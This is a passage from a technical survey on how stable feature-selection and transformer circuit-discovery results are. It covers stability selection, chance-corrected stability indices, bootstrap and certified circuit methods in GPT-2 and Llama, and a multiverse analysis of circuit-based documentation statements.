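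Predictions stabilized with far fewer samples than the gene lists did. In Kim's data, different lists gave the same prediction for up to 94.61 percent of patients with 300 samples. Fan, Oh and colleagues, in *Concordance among gene-expression-based predictors for breast cancer*, applied five published predictors with few genes in common to the same 295 tumors, and MDedge's *Four gene profiles predict similar ca outcomes* reports that four of the five largely agreed. A doctor who needs a prognosis can therefore use any of several lists, but Ein-Dor and colleagues warn that a gene's place on a predictive list does not show that it matters in the disease, so a biologist looking for a drug target cannot do the same.

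### How stability selection works

Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, turned resampling into a rule for choosing features. The rule works with almost any existing selection method. Their main example is the lasso, which fits a linear formula but penalizes large coefficients, so that many coefficients become exactly zero. The lasso selects the features whose coefficients are not zero, and a stronger penalty usually leaves fewer of them. Stability selection then works as follows:

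1. Choose a range of penalty strengths.
2. Draw half of the records at random, without replacement.
3. Run the lasso on this half at each penalty strength and record which features it selects.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 100 times.
5. Compute each feature's selection frequency at each penalty strength, and take the highest.
6. Keep the features whose highest frequency reaches a threshold π, usually between 0.6 and 0.9.

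Meinshausen and Bühlmann tested stability selection on data from 115 samples of a bacterium, covering the activity of 4,088 genes and the bacterium's rate of vitamin B2 production. They shuffled the values of all but six genes across the samples, which destroyed any connection between the shuffled genes and vitamin production. The ordinary lasso, with the penalty that predicted best on held-out data, still selected 14 shuffled genes. When they ranked the genes by selection frequency instead, at least four of the six intact genes stood out clearly from the shuffled ones. All six did when they also varied the penalty on each gene at random.

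### The bound on false selections

The method is popular largely because it comes with a guarantee. If V is the number of irrelevant features that stability selection keeps, then under two assumptions

E(V) ≤ q² / ((2π − 1)p)

where E(V) is the expected value of V, p is the number of features, and q is the average number that the base method selects from half of the data, counting every feature that it selects at any penalty strength in the range.

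Suppose there are 1,000 features, the base method selects 20 of them per run, and the threshold is 0.9. The bound is then 400 / (0.8 × 1,000) = 0.5, or at most one false feature in every two analyses on average. The reasoning goes like this:

1. If an irrelevant feature is no more likely to be selected than the average feature, its chance in any one run is at most 20/1,000 = 0.02.
2. Split the data into two halves with no records in common. The halves are independent, so the chance that both select the feature is at most 0.02² = 0.0004.
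3. To reach a frequency of 0.9, the feature can be missing from at most 10 percent of the halves. Those halves can spoil at most 20 percent of the pairs, so both halves must select the feature in at least 80 percent of pairs.
4. A share that averages at most 0.0004 can reach 0.8 with a probability of at most 0.0004/0.8 = 0.0005. (This is Markov's inequality.)
5. With at most 1,000 irrelevant features, the expected number that pass is at most 1,000 × 0.0005 = 0.5.

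The bound rises to 2 if we lower the threshold to 0.6, and to about 3.1 if we keep the threshold at 0.9 but let the base method select 50 features per run.

Step 1 assumes that the base method does no worse than random guessing, which Meinshausen and Bühlmann reasonably call harmless. It also assumes that the irrelevant features are exchangeable, meaning that swapping their labels would not change the probability of any pattern of selections. They concede that exchangeability is a stronger assumption than one would wish and that real data may violate it. For example, an irrelevant feature that closely tracks a relevant one will have a much higher chance of selection than 0.02, so step 1 fails for that feature.

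### Weaker assumptions and tighter bounds

Shah and Samworth (2011), in *Variable selection with error control*, removed both assumptions. The original bound also applies to the frequency over every possible half of the data, and even 15 records have 6,435 subsamples of seven. Shah and Samworth's version draws the halves in complementary pairs, as in step 2, and runs the base method on both halves. The new bound holds for any number of pairs, even one.

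In exchange, the bound limits how many features stability selection keeps from those the base method rarely selects, whether or not they are relevant. In the example above, a feature counts as rarely selected if its chance of selection is no higher than the average of 0.02. Stability selection will keep at most 0.02/0.8 = 2.5 percent as many of these features as a single run on half the data would select. A single run selects 20 features on average, so the limit is again 0.5.

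Shah and Samworth argue that an error bound for stability selection should count the selected features that the base method rarely selects, because resampling can only reveal what the base method tends to do. If the lasso selects an irrelevant feature from nearly every half of the data, stability selection will keep it too, and their bound still holds because it doesn't count that feature.

They tighten the bound by assuming that, for each rarely selected feature, the share of pairs in which both halves select it has a single-peaked distribution. With 50 pairs, this lowers the limit in the example from 0.5 to about 0.17. A stronger assumption about the distribution's shape, which matched their simulations well, lowers the limit further.

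These guarantees make stability selection miss many relevant features. Melikechi and Miller (2024), in *Integrated path stability selection*, simulated 100 datasets with 200 records and 1,000 features, of which 20 were relevant. Stability selection usually made no false selections but found few of the relevant features. The ordinary lasso found about 14 of the 20, along with more than 50 irrelevant ones. Melikechi and Miller therefore replaced the highest frequency in step 5 with an average over the whole range of penalties. They first convert each frequency x to (2x − 1)² or (2x − 1)³, and count any frequency below one half as zero. In one simulated dataset with 15 relevant features and a target of one false selection, the original method found 2 relevant features and the new versions found 6 and 8, the latter with one false selection.

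Researchers disagree about how much the threshold matters. Meinshausen and Bühlmann report that results hardly change between 0.6 and 0.9, but Melikechi and Miller cite several later studies in which the results did change. An auditor who uses the method should probably report results for more than one threshold.

*2D Stability Selection* (2026) addresses irrelevant features that correlate with relevant ones. It adds random noise to the data before each run and extends Shah and Samworth's bound to this case. The bound still requires independent records and fresh noise for every half of the data.

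### Relevant to the data or used by the model

All of this theory is about data. Meinshausen and Bühlmann call a selection false if the feature has a coefficient of zero in the formula that generated the data. An auditor instead wants to know which features a trained model uses.

The auditor could run stability selection on the model's own outputs instead of the real outcomes. But suppose a lender's model uses income and ignores home value, another input that is closely correlated with income among applicants. The lasso might still select home value in most halves of the data, because it predicts the model's decisions well. Yet changing only the home value on an application would not change the decision. A high selection frequency is a reason to run this test on a feature, but it cannot replace the test. Stability selection can also miss a feature that the model depends on heavily, such as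 employment when nearly every applicant in the sample is employed.

The bound also doesn't apply to the repeated searches of the previous section, because the argument needs two independent halves of data and those searches were 100 runs with different seeds on the same data. A feature may appear in all 100 runs only because of a quirk they share. When explaining a single prediction, researchers may have nothing to split except the background records or the artificial inputs that the method generates. For a circuit, researchers can resample the prompts.

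### An index that corrects for chance

Researchers also need a single number for how much the selected sets vary between runs, and by early 2018 they had at least 15 measures for this. *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms* (Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown, 2018) lists five properties that such a measure should have and proves that none of the 15 has all five. Average Jaccard overlap, for instance, has four of them but does not correct for chance. Two random sets of 9 features out of 10 have an overlap of at least 0.8, so a method that chooses at random can look very stable just because it selects many features.

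Their own index has all five properties. For M runs and d features, it is

Φ = 1 − (average of s² over the features) / ((k/d)(1 − k/d))

where k is the average number of features selected per run, and s² measures how much the selection of one feature varies between runs:

s² = M/(M − 1) × f(1 − f)

Here f is the feature's selection frequency. A feature's s² is 0 when every run or no run selects it, and largest when half of the runs do. The denominator is the average s² expected if each run selected its features at random. The index is therefore 1 when all runs select the same features and 0 on average for random selection.

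If every run selects the same number of features, the index has a simpler form:

Φ = (r − k²/d) / (k − k²/d)

where r is the average number of features that two runs share, and k²/d is the number they would share by chance. We can apply this to the breast cancer lists, with k = 70 and d = 5,852. The lists from overlapping groups of patients, which shared 33.7 genes, have an index of 0.48. The lists from bootstrap samples, which shared 12.2, have an index of 0.16. Nogueira and colleagues suggest reading values below 0.40 as poor agreement and values above 0.75 as excellent.

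The index equals Fleiss' kappa, an older measure of how well several doctors agree when they sort patients into two groups. Here each run corresponds to a doctor and each feature to a patient. Statisticians had already derived the sampling error of kappa, so Nogueira and colleagues could provide confidence intervals and a test of whether one selection method is more stable than another. The intervals assume that the runs are independent samples, and they describe how stable the method is, not whether its selections are correct.

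### Two good explanations that look like noise

Suppose that a search on the four-feature model returns {a,b} in half of its runs and {c,d} in the other half. Each feature has a selection frequency of 0.5, so stability selection returns nothing with a threshold of either 0.9 or 0.6. Bolasso, a related method that keeps only the features selected in every bootstrap sample, would also return nothing. Melikechi and Miller's formula gives all four features a score of zero because 2 × 0.5 − 1 = 0.

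Lowering the threshold to 0.5 doesn't help much. If the runs split exactly evenly, the method returns all four features, which are sufficient but not minimal. If they split 52 to 48 in favor of {a,b}, it returns only {a,b} and drops an equally good explanation because of a difference of four runs in a hundred.

The stability index also fails to distinguish a search that alternates between two correct pairs of features from one that picks pairs at random. Two runs of the alternating search share both features half the time and none otherwise, so they share one on average. Two random pairs out of four features also share one on average, so the index is about 0 in both cases. (If the alternating search returns each pair in exactly 50 of 100 runs, the index is −0.01, the lowest value possible for that many runs.)

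| Measure | {a,b} or {c,d}, half the time each | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Selection frequency of each feature | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Stability index | about 0 | about 0 |
| Average Jaccard overlap | 0.5 | 0.39 |
| Runs that select both a and b | 50% | 17% |
| Runs that select both a and c | 0% | 17% |
| Runs that select a or c or both | 100% | 83% |
| Different explanations returned | 2 | 6 |

Jaccard overlap detects a difference (0.5 against 0.39), but we need the lower rows to identify the kind of instability. We should therefore count whole explanations as well as features. Two explanations that each appear 50 times in 100 runs suggest two real alternatives, while six that each appear about 17 times suggest that the search is choosing at random.

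In the original theory, Meinshausen and Bühlmann define selection probabilities for sets of features as well as single features, and suggest recording how often a run selects all members of a set, or at least one. In the four-feature model, every run selects at least one of a and c, and at least one feature from each of the other three mixed pairs. These four pairs are the necessary reasons, the smallest sets of features whose removal overturns the decision, so the pattern of joint selections contains the model's whole logic.

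Counting whole explanations works less well when there are very many of them. For the formula with 20 pairs of features, 100 runs that each chose at random among the 1,048,576 minimal explanations would almost certainly return 100 different ones. Joint selection is still informative, and the 40 features form only 780 possible pairs to check. Every run would include exactly one of a1 and b1, whereas runs that picked any 20 of the 40 features at random would do so only about half the time.

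A high stability score can also be misleading. If {a,b} and {c,d} are equally good and the search breaks ties alphabetically, it always selects {a,b}. The stability index is then 1, and stability selection keeps {a,b} at any threshold, but neither result shows that {c,d} is equally good.

### Multiple Markov boundaries

The same problem occurs in data, even with unlimited records. A Markov boundary of a target is a set of variables that contains all the available information about the target, when no smaller part of the set does. It is the counterpart, for a whole population, of a minimal sufficient explanation for one decision. *Algorithms for Discovery of Multiple Markov Boundaries* (Statnikov, Lytkin and colleagues, 2013) explains that a target has only one Markov boundary if the data satisfy the intersection property, but can have several if they don't.

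Statnikov and Aliferis (2010), in *Analysis and Computational Dissection of Molecular Signature Multiplicity*, give an example with three genes, A, B and C, and a disease T, in which both {A,C} and {B,C} are Markov boundaries of T. A and B need not be copies of each other. Each could, for instance, have a level of 0, 1 or 2, with the two always at 0 together but otherwise varying independently. If the disease depends on A only through whether A is at 0, then B carries exactly as much information about the disease as A does, although neither gene's level determines the other's.

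The choice matters for treatment because, in the example, A causes the disease, while B only varies with A. A program that returns only {B,C} leads researchers to the wrong gene, even though no other set predicts the disease better.

Statnikov and Aliferis used this idea to challenge the view that gene lists disagree only because studies are too small. They generated artificial data that closely imitate real gene activity, with sample sizes from 300 to 30,000. The number of gene sets that predicted best fell at first as sample size increased, but from 4,500 samples onward it stayed between 160 and 644, with no sign of shrinking to one. Small samples thus create some of the multiplicity, and the rest comes from genes that carry the same information.

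This conflicts less than it seems to with Ein-Dor and colleagues' estimate of several thousand patients. They asked when a fixed rule, such as taking the genes with the highest correlations, would select similar lists from two samples of patients. With enough patients it will, because the true correlations have a definite order. Statnikov and Aliferis asked how many other lists predict as well as that one. A larger study can therefore make the selected list stable without reducing the number of lists that predict equally well.

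Resampling becomes a worse way to find alternative feature sets as the sample grows. Statnikov and Aliferis point out that methods based on bootstrap samples may stop producing different gene sets when the sample is large, even though the other sets still exist.

Their own algorithm searches for alternatives deliberately. It finds one Markov boundary, removes some of its variables from the data, and searches again. If the new set predicts the target as well as the first, the algorithm adds it to the list, then tries removing a different group of variables. In a simulation with 72 Markov boundaries that all shared one variable, it found all 72. Deleting everything found and starting over, as Carter and colleagues did with words, found only one, and the bootstrap methods missed many or included superfluous variables.

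Statnikov and Aliferis also tested the algorithm on real data, using it to find gene sets in six cancer datasets and testing those sets on patients from other laboratories or measured with other equipment. In five of the six datasets, its gene sets predicted as well as the best method tested, while each of the other methods did so in at most two. The search finished within hours on these datasets, each with more than 10,000 measurements per patient. In principle, such a search could take impractically long, because the number of Markov boundaries can grow exponentially with the number of variables.

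## Circuit discovery on resampled inputs

Circuit searches score each connection on many prompts, so researchers can resample prompts the way statisticians resample patients. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux and colleagues did this for GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and the instruction-tuned version of that Llama model, using three standard tasks. In name prediction, the model has to complete a sentence such as "After Ann and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a ball to" with "Ann". In verb agreement, it has to choose a singular or plural verb to match a noun. In the year task, it has to give a war an end year later than its start year. The researchers drew 100 bootstrap samples of the prompts and reran the whole EAP-IG search on each.

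### How small differences in scores change a circuit

The instability appears even without approximation. Méloux and colleagues measured exactly how much the output changes when each edge carries its corrupted value, but only in GPT-2 small, because 100 prompts alone would take about 6.5 million model runs. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often close to half the mean effect, so an edge can matter a great deal for one prompt and much less for another, even when both test the same behaviour.

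Gradient approximations add noise. With EAP, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

Averaging over prompts reduces both kinds of variation, but the search then applies a hard cut-off. Suppose two edges have true average effects of 1.00 and 0.95, and only one of them fits in the circuit. With 100 prompts and a standard deviation of half the mean, the weaker edge has the higher measured average about 23 percent of the time, if the errors are independent. If the standard deviation equals the mean, this rises to 36 percent. Choosing the wrong edge hardly affects the total score, but in a circuit of three edges it lowers the Jaccard overlap from 1 to 0.5.

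### Overlap between the resulting circuits

Besides the bootstrap, Méloux and colleagues tried newly generated datasets and paraphrased prompts. The published averages for these three changes don't all cover the same tasks, because verb agreement had no paraphrases. The last column therefore averages only the five model-task combinations with results for all three.

| Change to the prompts | Mean overlap, as published | Mean overlap, same five combinations |
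|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 0.561 | 0.43 |
| New datasets | 0.790 | 0.75 |
| Paraphrases | 0.799 | 0.80 |

The published bootstrap average includes a perfect 1.00 for verb agreement in GPT-2, where the circuit had a single edge. The other seven combinations average 0.50.

Méloux and colleagues conclude that the general mechanism is more robust to changes in the prompts than the individual edges are to sampling noise. But the bootstrap is meant to imitate drawing new datasets of the same size, so the first two rows should be similar. The experiments probably differed in other ways too. For the base Llama model on name prediction, the circuits gave a different answer from the full model on 66 percent of inputs in the bootstrap experiment but only 15 percent with new datasets.

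These error rates also affect how to interpret the instability. In the bootstrap experiment, the Llama circuits for name prediction and verb agreement disagreed with the full model on 66 to 80 percent of inputs. They were poor explanations, so it isn't surprising that they varied. The year task is stronger evidence because the Llama circuits had a lower error there, about 21 percent, and their average overlap was still only 0.42 for the base model and 0.33 for the other.

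The researchers also found less stability in the Llama models than in GPT-2, and take this as a sign that the methods do not scale easily. They may be right, but differences in circuit size complicate the comparison. With the default settings, the name-prediction circuit had 20 edges in GPT-2 and only 7 in each Llama model, so each swapped edge changed a larger share of the circuit in Llama.

### Changing the settings instead of the data

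Méloux and colleagues then kept the data fixed and ran seven versions of the search on the instruction-trained Llama model. They compared each result with a median circuit computed from all seven.

In the year task, the median circuit had 28 edges. Replacing the rest of the network with values from corrupted prompts, instead of average values, lowered the overlap with this circuit to 0.571. Taking the median score across prompts, instead of the sum, lowered it to 0.086. The resulting circuit had 10 edges, and the reported overlap implies that it shared 3 of them with the median circuit. Their errors were almost the same, 0.20 and 0.19.

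In name prediction, a version that uses the gradient at only two points returned a circuit with an overlap of 0.071, meaning that circuits of nine and six edges shared only one. Both circuits had errors of about 0.7, so neither explained much. Two other versions returned the same six edges but had errors of 0.69 and 0.82, presumably because they filled in the rest of the network differently. The circuits for verb agreement were much more stable, with no overlap below 0.53.

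Changing the method's settings can also reveal an alternative circuit that resampling misses. For verb agreement in GPT-2, every bootstrap run found the same single-edge circuit. Another version of EAP-IG found a 21-edge circuit that did not include that edge and had slightly lower error (0.05 compared with 0.06).

The variation is far from random, with a small core of edges recurring in most circuits and many others appearing in only some. When the researchers varied many settings and the data together for the year task in GPT-2, they obtained 330 circuits that used only 464 of the 32,491 available edges. About half of these edges appeared in at least 10 percent of the circuits. The paper counts seven edges that appeared in more than 80 percent, but its list of frequencies shows only four above 80 percent and seven above 70. Plain Jaccard overlap gives core edges and the rest equal weight,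 which Méloux and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

### Why variance does not prove multiplicity

Méloux and colleagues measured how much a search's output varies, which they distinguish from non-identifiability, a problem that would remain even with unlimited data. Non-identifiability would produce high variance, but so would too few prompts or a crude approximation. In GPT-2, the overlaps between pairs of circuits sometimes clustered around several values. The search may have been alternating between distinct circuits, or a few edges may just have been close to the cut-off.

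More data would help separate these possibilities. With enough data, edges whose true effects differ slightly will keep the same order across resamples, while the order of exactly tied edges will remain arbitrary. As with the gene lists, though, a stable result would not rule out an equally good alternative.

Better approximations help too. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, trace part of the noise to the way EAP-IG multiplies an average slope by the total change in an edge's value a. Their method, CEAP, multiplies the slope at each of the K steps from the corrupted prompt to the normal one by the change in that step:

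EAP-IG: (a_K − a_0) × (average of the K slopes)

CEAP: sum over the steps of slope_k × (a_{k+1} − a_k)

The difference matters when an edge's value changes most during steps where the output does not respond to it. Wu and colleagues construct an example with two branches that change the output by 2/3 and 1. EAP-IG scores them 10/9 and 1, which reverses their order. (The paper gives the scores as 10/3 and 3 because it drops a common factor.) Wu and colleagues also prove that CEAP always orders branches correctly when the output is the sum of the branches' contributions.

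They then drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000, for each of three tasks and four models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. Across samples, CEAP's circuits overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's, so some of the instability was avoidable. But CEAP's circuits were not consistently more faithful.

Circuits also vary because the model uses different ones for different phrasings. When Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each verb-agreement prompt in GPT-2, the circuits fell into two groups by sentence pattern, and the groups barely overlapped. In one case, they applied the circuit from a sentence beginning "The senators like to watch" to one beginning "The teachers the parent". On the second sentence, the full model gave the expected plural verbs 0.12 more probability than singular verbs, but with the borrowed circuit, it gave singular verbs 0.22 more.

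The overlap of 0.799 under paraphrase may not conflict with this, because that figure leaves out verb agreement and compares circuits averaged over datasets. Averaging can produce a stable circuit that doesn't describe any single prompt well. The average can also change when the mix of sentence patterns changes, even if every score is exact and no two circuits have the same score.

### A proposed minimum for reporting

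Méloux and colleagues recommend that anyone who publishes a circuit report its average overlap across at least 100 bootstrap samples. They tentatively suggest a minimum of 0.8 for calling a circuit stable, and recommend adding caveats about the structure of any circuit that scores lower. They want wider discussion before anyone adopts a threshold. Of the eight combinations in their own bootstrap results, only the single-edge circuit passes, and the next highest overlap is 0.69.

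A fixed threshold is stricter for small circuits than for large ones. At a threshold of 0.8, a circuit with fewer than nine edges fails after one edge is swapped, while a circuit of 100 edges still passes after 11 swaps. Overlap also doesn't measure quality. Wu and colleagues point out that a method could score perfectly by always returning the same circuit, whatever the task.

### A guarantee from random deletion

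Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, try to remove the instability rather than measure it. Their procedure works with any circuit search and resembles stability selection:

1. Delete each example in the dataset at random, with probability p.
2. Run the circuit search on the examples that remain.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often the search includes each component.
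4. Keep a component if its inclusion probability is above a threshold τ, with allowance for sampling error, and certify it as excluded if its exclusion probability is above τ. Otherwise abstain, which also leaves it out of the circuit.

The guarantee covers edits to the dataset, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one example. It holds for up to r edits, where

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down.

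If someone edits r examples, the random deletion removes all of them with probability p^r. The search then runs on the same data as it would have without the edits and returns the same circuit. The edits can therefore change a component's inclusion probability by at most 1 − p^r. In the image experiments, p was 0.6 and τ was 0.95. One edit could lower an inclusion probability from 0.95 to 0.55 at worst, which is still a majority. Two edits could lower it to 0.31, so a majority is guaranteed only for r = 1, in a dataset of 50 images.

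The paper's theorem states that a component certified as included stays certified after the edits, but this argument proves only that most runs would still include it. A component whose inclusion rate falls from 0.95 to 0.55 is still included in most runs but no longer passes the threshold, so repeating the whole procedure on the edited dataset could return a different certified circuit.

Guaranteeing stability against more edits requires deleting more data. For language tasks, Anani and colleagues certify circuits in GPT-2 against as many as 59 edits, using datasets of 100 prompts and a deletion probability of 0.99. Each sample keeps only one prompt on average, and 37 percent of samples would contain none. The result is robust to changes in the data partly because each run uses very little of it.

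Anani and colleagues also found that certified circuits agreed closely across random seeds, with a mean overlap of 0.973 over 40 seeds for each of 100 ImageNet classes. They present this as an answer to the instability that Méloux and colleagues found, but the two experiments measure different things. In the bootstrap experiment, the data changed and each circuit came from a single search, whereas Anani and colleagues kept the same 50 images per class and changed only the random deletions. Each of their runs combined 1,000 votes, which estimate a probability of 0.95 to within about 0.007, so only components very close to the threshold could change between seeds.

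A fairer test is to find the circuits again on different images. Anani and colleagues did this with four shifted datasets, including some with blurred images or unusual backgrounds. Certified circuits generally had a higher median overlap with their original versions than ordinary circuits did, although on one dataset the overlap varied widely for both kinds.

### Stable, but not necessarily right or unique

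The guarantee does not cover the choice of search algorithm, its settings or the corrupted prompts. Changes of this kind produced the overlaps of 0.086 and 0.071, so certification would not have prevented them. Certification also handles ties no better than stability selection. It confirms one of two equally good circuits if the search always finds that one, and returns an empty circuit if the search alternates evenly between two that share no components.

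Certification also doesn't show that the circuit matches the model. Anani and colleagues report that certified circuits for a large image network identified their class in 95 percent of ImageNet images, compared with 83 percent for ordinary circuits, while using about half as many components. On photographs chosen to fool classifiers, the certified circuits were right 94 percent of the time and the full network only 7 percent. The circuits and the network must therefore disagree on at least 87 percent of those photographs, though Anani and colleagues see the result as evidence that the circuits capture the concept itself. The test also uses only images of each circuit's own class, so a circuit that labeled every image "crocodile" would get a perfect score for crocodiles.

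For the class "digital watch", the components that certification dropped responded mostly to hands and wrists. Anani and colleagues count this as an improvement because hands and wrists are spurious cues. But if the network relies on those cues to recognize watches, an auditor needs to know that. The researchers also warn against reading a certified circuit as a complete account of the model, since the guarantee applies only to one dataset and one kind of change.

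### Stability in standard tools

Stability checks are starting to appear in general interpretability software. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) presents CircuitKIT, a library whose standard evaluation runs six checks on a circuit with one command. One check repeats the search on new samples and reports the Jaccard overlap between the resulting circuits and the rank correlation between the components' scores. For EAP-IG on six model families and two tasks, the average overlap ranged from 0.80 to 0.92.

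All 12 of these results would meet the proposed minimum of 0.8, but each comes from only three samples. The circuits also consist of whole attention heads and layers rather than edges, and they keep about 70 percent of these components, so two random selections of that size would already overlap by about 0.54. For GPT-2 on name prediction, CircuitKIT's overlap of 0.80 corresponds to about 0.64 on the chance-corrected index of Nogueira and colleagues. Méloux and colleagues found an overlap of 0.67 for the same model and task. That corresponds to about 0.80 on the index, because two random circuits of 20 edges would almost never share any. Their circuits are therefore more stable after correcting for chance, despite the lower Jaccard overlap.

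CircuitKIT's other checks show why stability should not be the only test of a circuit. On the same task, one search method found a circuit that scored well on both faithfulness tests, yet its top 15 components included none of the attention heads that earlier researchers had identified by hand. Seth and colleagues have not yet tested whether more stable circuits lead to more reliable results when engineers use them to modify a model.

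## Circuits found under different objectives and settings

The circuit found depends on the search settings as well as the prompts, and two analysts could easily choose different settings without either making a mistake.

### One circuit, many faithfulness scores

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, kept a circuit fixed and changed only the test. They used the hand-built circuit for name prediction in GPT-2. Its discoverers had ablated (switched off) the rest of the network and measured how much of the model's preference for the right name survived:

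faithfulness = 100 × (circuit's preference for the right name) / (full model's preference)

A score of 100 percent means that the circuit ranks the correct name above the wrong one by as much as the model does, and a negative score means that the circuit ranks the wrong name higher. The discoverers reported 87 percent. Other reasonable versions of the test gave scores above 100 percent or below 0.

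Ablating individual edges instead of whole components raised the score, while filling in values from a corrupted prompt instead of average values lowered it. Computing the percentage for each prompt and then averaging gave much higher scores than dividing one average by the other. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier circuit studies and found that no two had used the same combination of choices.

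They argue that the ablation partly defines the task. One of their examples is a tiny network, compiled from a known program, that reports what share of the characters so far are x's. One of its edges carries only the position of each character. Positions are the same in every prompt, so replacing the edge's value with one from another prompt changes nothing, and the correct circuit leaves the edge out. Setting the value to zero destroys the position information, so the correct circuit for that ablation includes the edge. The network therefore has two correct circuits, one for each ablation. Three search algorithms had seemed to miss the correct circuit, but they recovered it perfectly when the researchers compared their results with the circuit for the ablation the algorithms used.

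Most studies keep all of a component's outgoing edges if the circuit contains any of them. Makou and colleagues found that this also inflates scores. It raised the accuracy of one set of core edges by 22 to 85 percentage points, depending on the model, compared with keeping only the selected edges.

### Multiverse analysis

Psychologists handle this situation with a multiverse analysis, in which they run every defensible combination of choices and report how much the conclusion changes. *IPMAN* (2026) traces the name to a 2016 proposal by Steegen and colleagues, who applied the method to choices in data processing. Researchers now also vary statistical choices.

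*Exploring the Garden of Forking Paths in Empirical Software Engineering Research* (2025) reanalyzed a published study in 3,072 ways, and only six reproduced the original result for all four outcomes. In about a third of the analyses, at least one result pointed in the opposite direction, and in another third, at least one statistical model could not be fitted.

Researchers disagree about what the method is for. Some use it to draw a joint conclusion from all the specifications, but according to *IPMAN*, scholars tend to use it only to find out which choices matter. They usually do this by fitting a regression that predicts the result from the choices. *Pinpointing Pivot Points* (2026) warns that the regression can misrepresent the multiverse it summarizes.

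A multiverse analysis can also overstate uncertainty. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) cites Auspurg's criticism that one political-science example did so because most of its combinations of choices were inferior. Choices that are individually defensible can still produce combinations that nobody would use.

### From circuits to written statements

Mahale applied the method to circuits in August 2026. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to file technical documentation, including a description of the system's general logic, and a circuit is one possible source for that description. Mahale asked whether two analysts with the same model and tool would file the same description.

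The model was GPT-2 small and the task was name prediction. Mahale took every option from a published implementation and fixed the analysis plan before the main run. The grid combined:

- seven discovery objectives, which score the edges
- seven ablation methods, five of which also need one of four kinds of corrupted prompt, for 22 combinations in all
- four metrics for judging the resulting circuit
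- three thresholds
- two prompt variants
- five seeds, each of which selects different prompts

One of the seven discovery objectives crashed every time because of an error in the software library. Mahale did not fix the error because the library was part of what the study tested. The other six objectives gave 15,840 specifications. No circuit met the threshold in 8,279 of them, and the remaining 7,561 produced a statement.

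A fixed program turned each circuit into a statement about which layers do most of the work and how widely the circuit spreads. Mahale avoided using a language model for this step because its own variation would have contaminated the result. Nine different statements came out, with these shares:

| Main layers | Sparse | Moderate | Distributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 6.3% | 0.5% | 41.1% |
| Middle | 3.6% | 3.7% | 1.2% |
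| Late | 28.5% | 8.7% | 6.5% |

The most common statement has a share of 41.1 percent (the modal share), and the second most common contradicts it. The two explain the same behaviour of the same model, one by a distributed circuit in the early layers and the other by a sparse circuit in the late layers.

The flip rate is the probability that two different specifications, drawn at random, lead to different statements:

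F = 1 − (sum over statements of n(n − 1)) / (N(N − 1))

Here n is the number of specifications that produce a particular statement and N is the total number of specifications. Two random specifications both produce the most common statement 16.9 percent of the time and the second most common 8.1 percent of the time. The other seven statements add 1.8 points, so the two specifications match 26.8 percent of the time and differ 73.2 percent of the time. With nine possible statements, F cannot exceed about 89 percent.

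Moving the boundaries between the size classes changed the flip rate little, to between 70 and 77 percent. When the statement included only the layers, not size, the rate was still 57.3 percent.

### Which choices matter

Mahale measured the effect of a choice by comparing only pairs of specifications that agree on it. This method uses the grid directly and requires no regression.

| Choice held fixed | Remaining flip rate |
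|---|---|
| None | 73.2% |
| Metric | 59.4% |
| Ablation method | 70.1% |
| Discovery objective | 70.2% |
| Threshold | 70.7% |
| Corrupted prompts | 70.9% |
| Prompt variant | 72.3% |
| Seed | 73.1% |

The choice of metric matters most, but even if a regulator prescribed one, the statement would still change in most pairs of specifications. Fixing the seed makes almost no difference to how often it changes. This doesn't mean that new prompts never change the statement, because two specifications with the same seed usually differ in several other ways, any of which can change it.

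Circuit size has a larger effect than any single choice in the table. The metric and the threshold determine it, so an analyst sets it only indirectly. It ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges. Among pairs of circuits with the same number of edges, statements about the layers alone flip in 27.1 percent.

That average combines two very different groups. All 2,692 circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 edges gave the same statement. For smaller circuits, Mahale's figures for each size, which use the full statement, imply a flip rate of about 45 percent between circuits of equal size. Agreement among the largest circuits is also easy to get, since even 1,000 randomly drawn edges touch every attention head and layer in GPT-2 and always produce the same statement.

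This explains an odd result in the comparison with random circuits. Mahale drew random circuits with the same sizes as the real ones, and their statements flipped less often (67.7 percent against 73.2). When size is held fixed, the real circuits' statements flip less often (27.5 percent against 42.3), so the searches do find something. But between 500 and 2,000 edges, the real circuits' statements still flip more often, because random circuits of that size nearly all get the same statement.

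Circuit size also affects the edge overlaps. The median pair of circuits has a Jaccard overlap of 0.04. But a circuit of 10 edges and one of 10,000 can overlap by at most 0.001, even if the larger contains the smaller. Such pairs make up 18 percent of the total.

### The discarded half

The threshold rule discarded 52.3 percent of the specifications. It rejected only 13 of the 3,960 that used comprehensiveness, but 63 percent of those that used KL divergence, 68 percent of those that used the preference for the right name, and 78 percent of those that used sufficiency. As a result, comprehensiveness supplied 52 percent of the statements instead of the intended quarter.

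The 73.2 percent is therefore an average over an unbalanced group, and a different threshold rule could raise or lower it. The discarded specifications also weaken the case for the most common statement, because an analyst whose settings produce no circuit has nothing to report. Only 19.6 percent of all 15,840 specifications that ran support that statement.

Mahale calls the flip rate a lower bound because the library lacks some defensible methods, such as a newer ablation technique. But adding a method whose circuits mostly gave the most common statement would lower the rate. The confidence interval (72.5 to 73.8 percent) applies only to this grid and doesn't measure how often two real auditors would disagree, since auditors would probably mostly use a few popular settings.

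The study covers one model and one task. Mahale has registered a replication on Pythia-160m, a model from a different family, but has not yet run it.

### Different circuits with a common core

Researchers often write about "the" circuit for a task, which assumes that each function has one, or nearly one, privileged mechanism inside the network. Chen and colleagues call this assumption the Functional Anisotropy Hypothesis. Benchmarks that reward the smallest faithful circuit also rely on it, because they are built on the premise that compression leads towards a unique core. Makou and colleagues found evidence against a unique circuit but for a common core.

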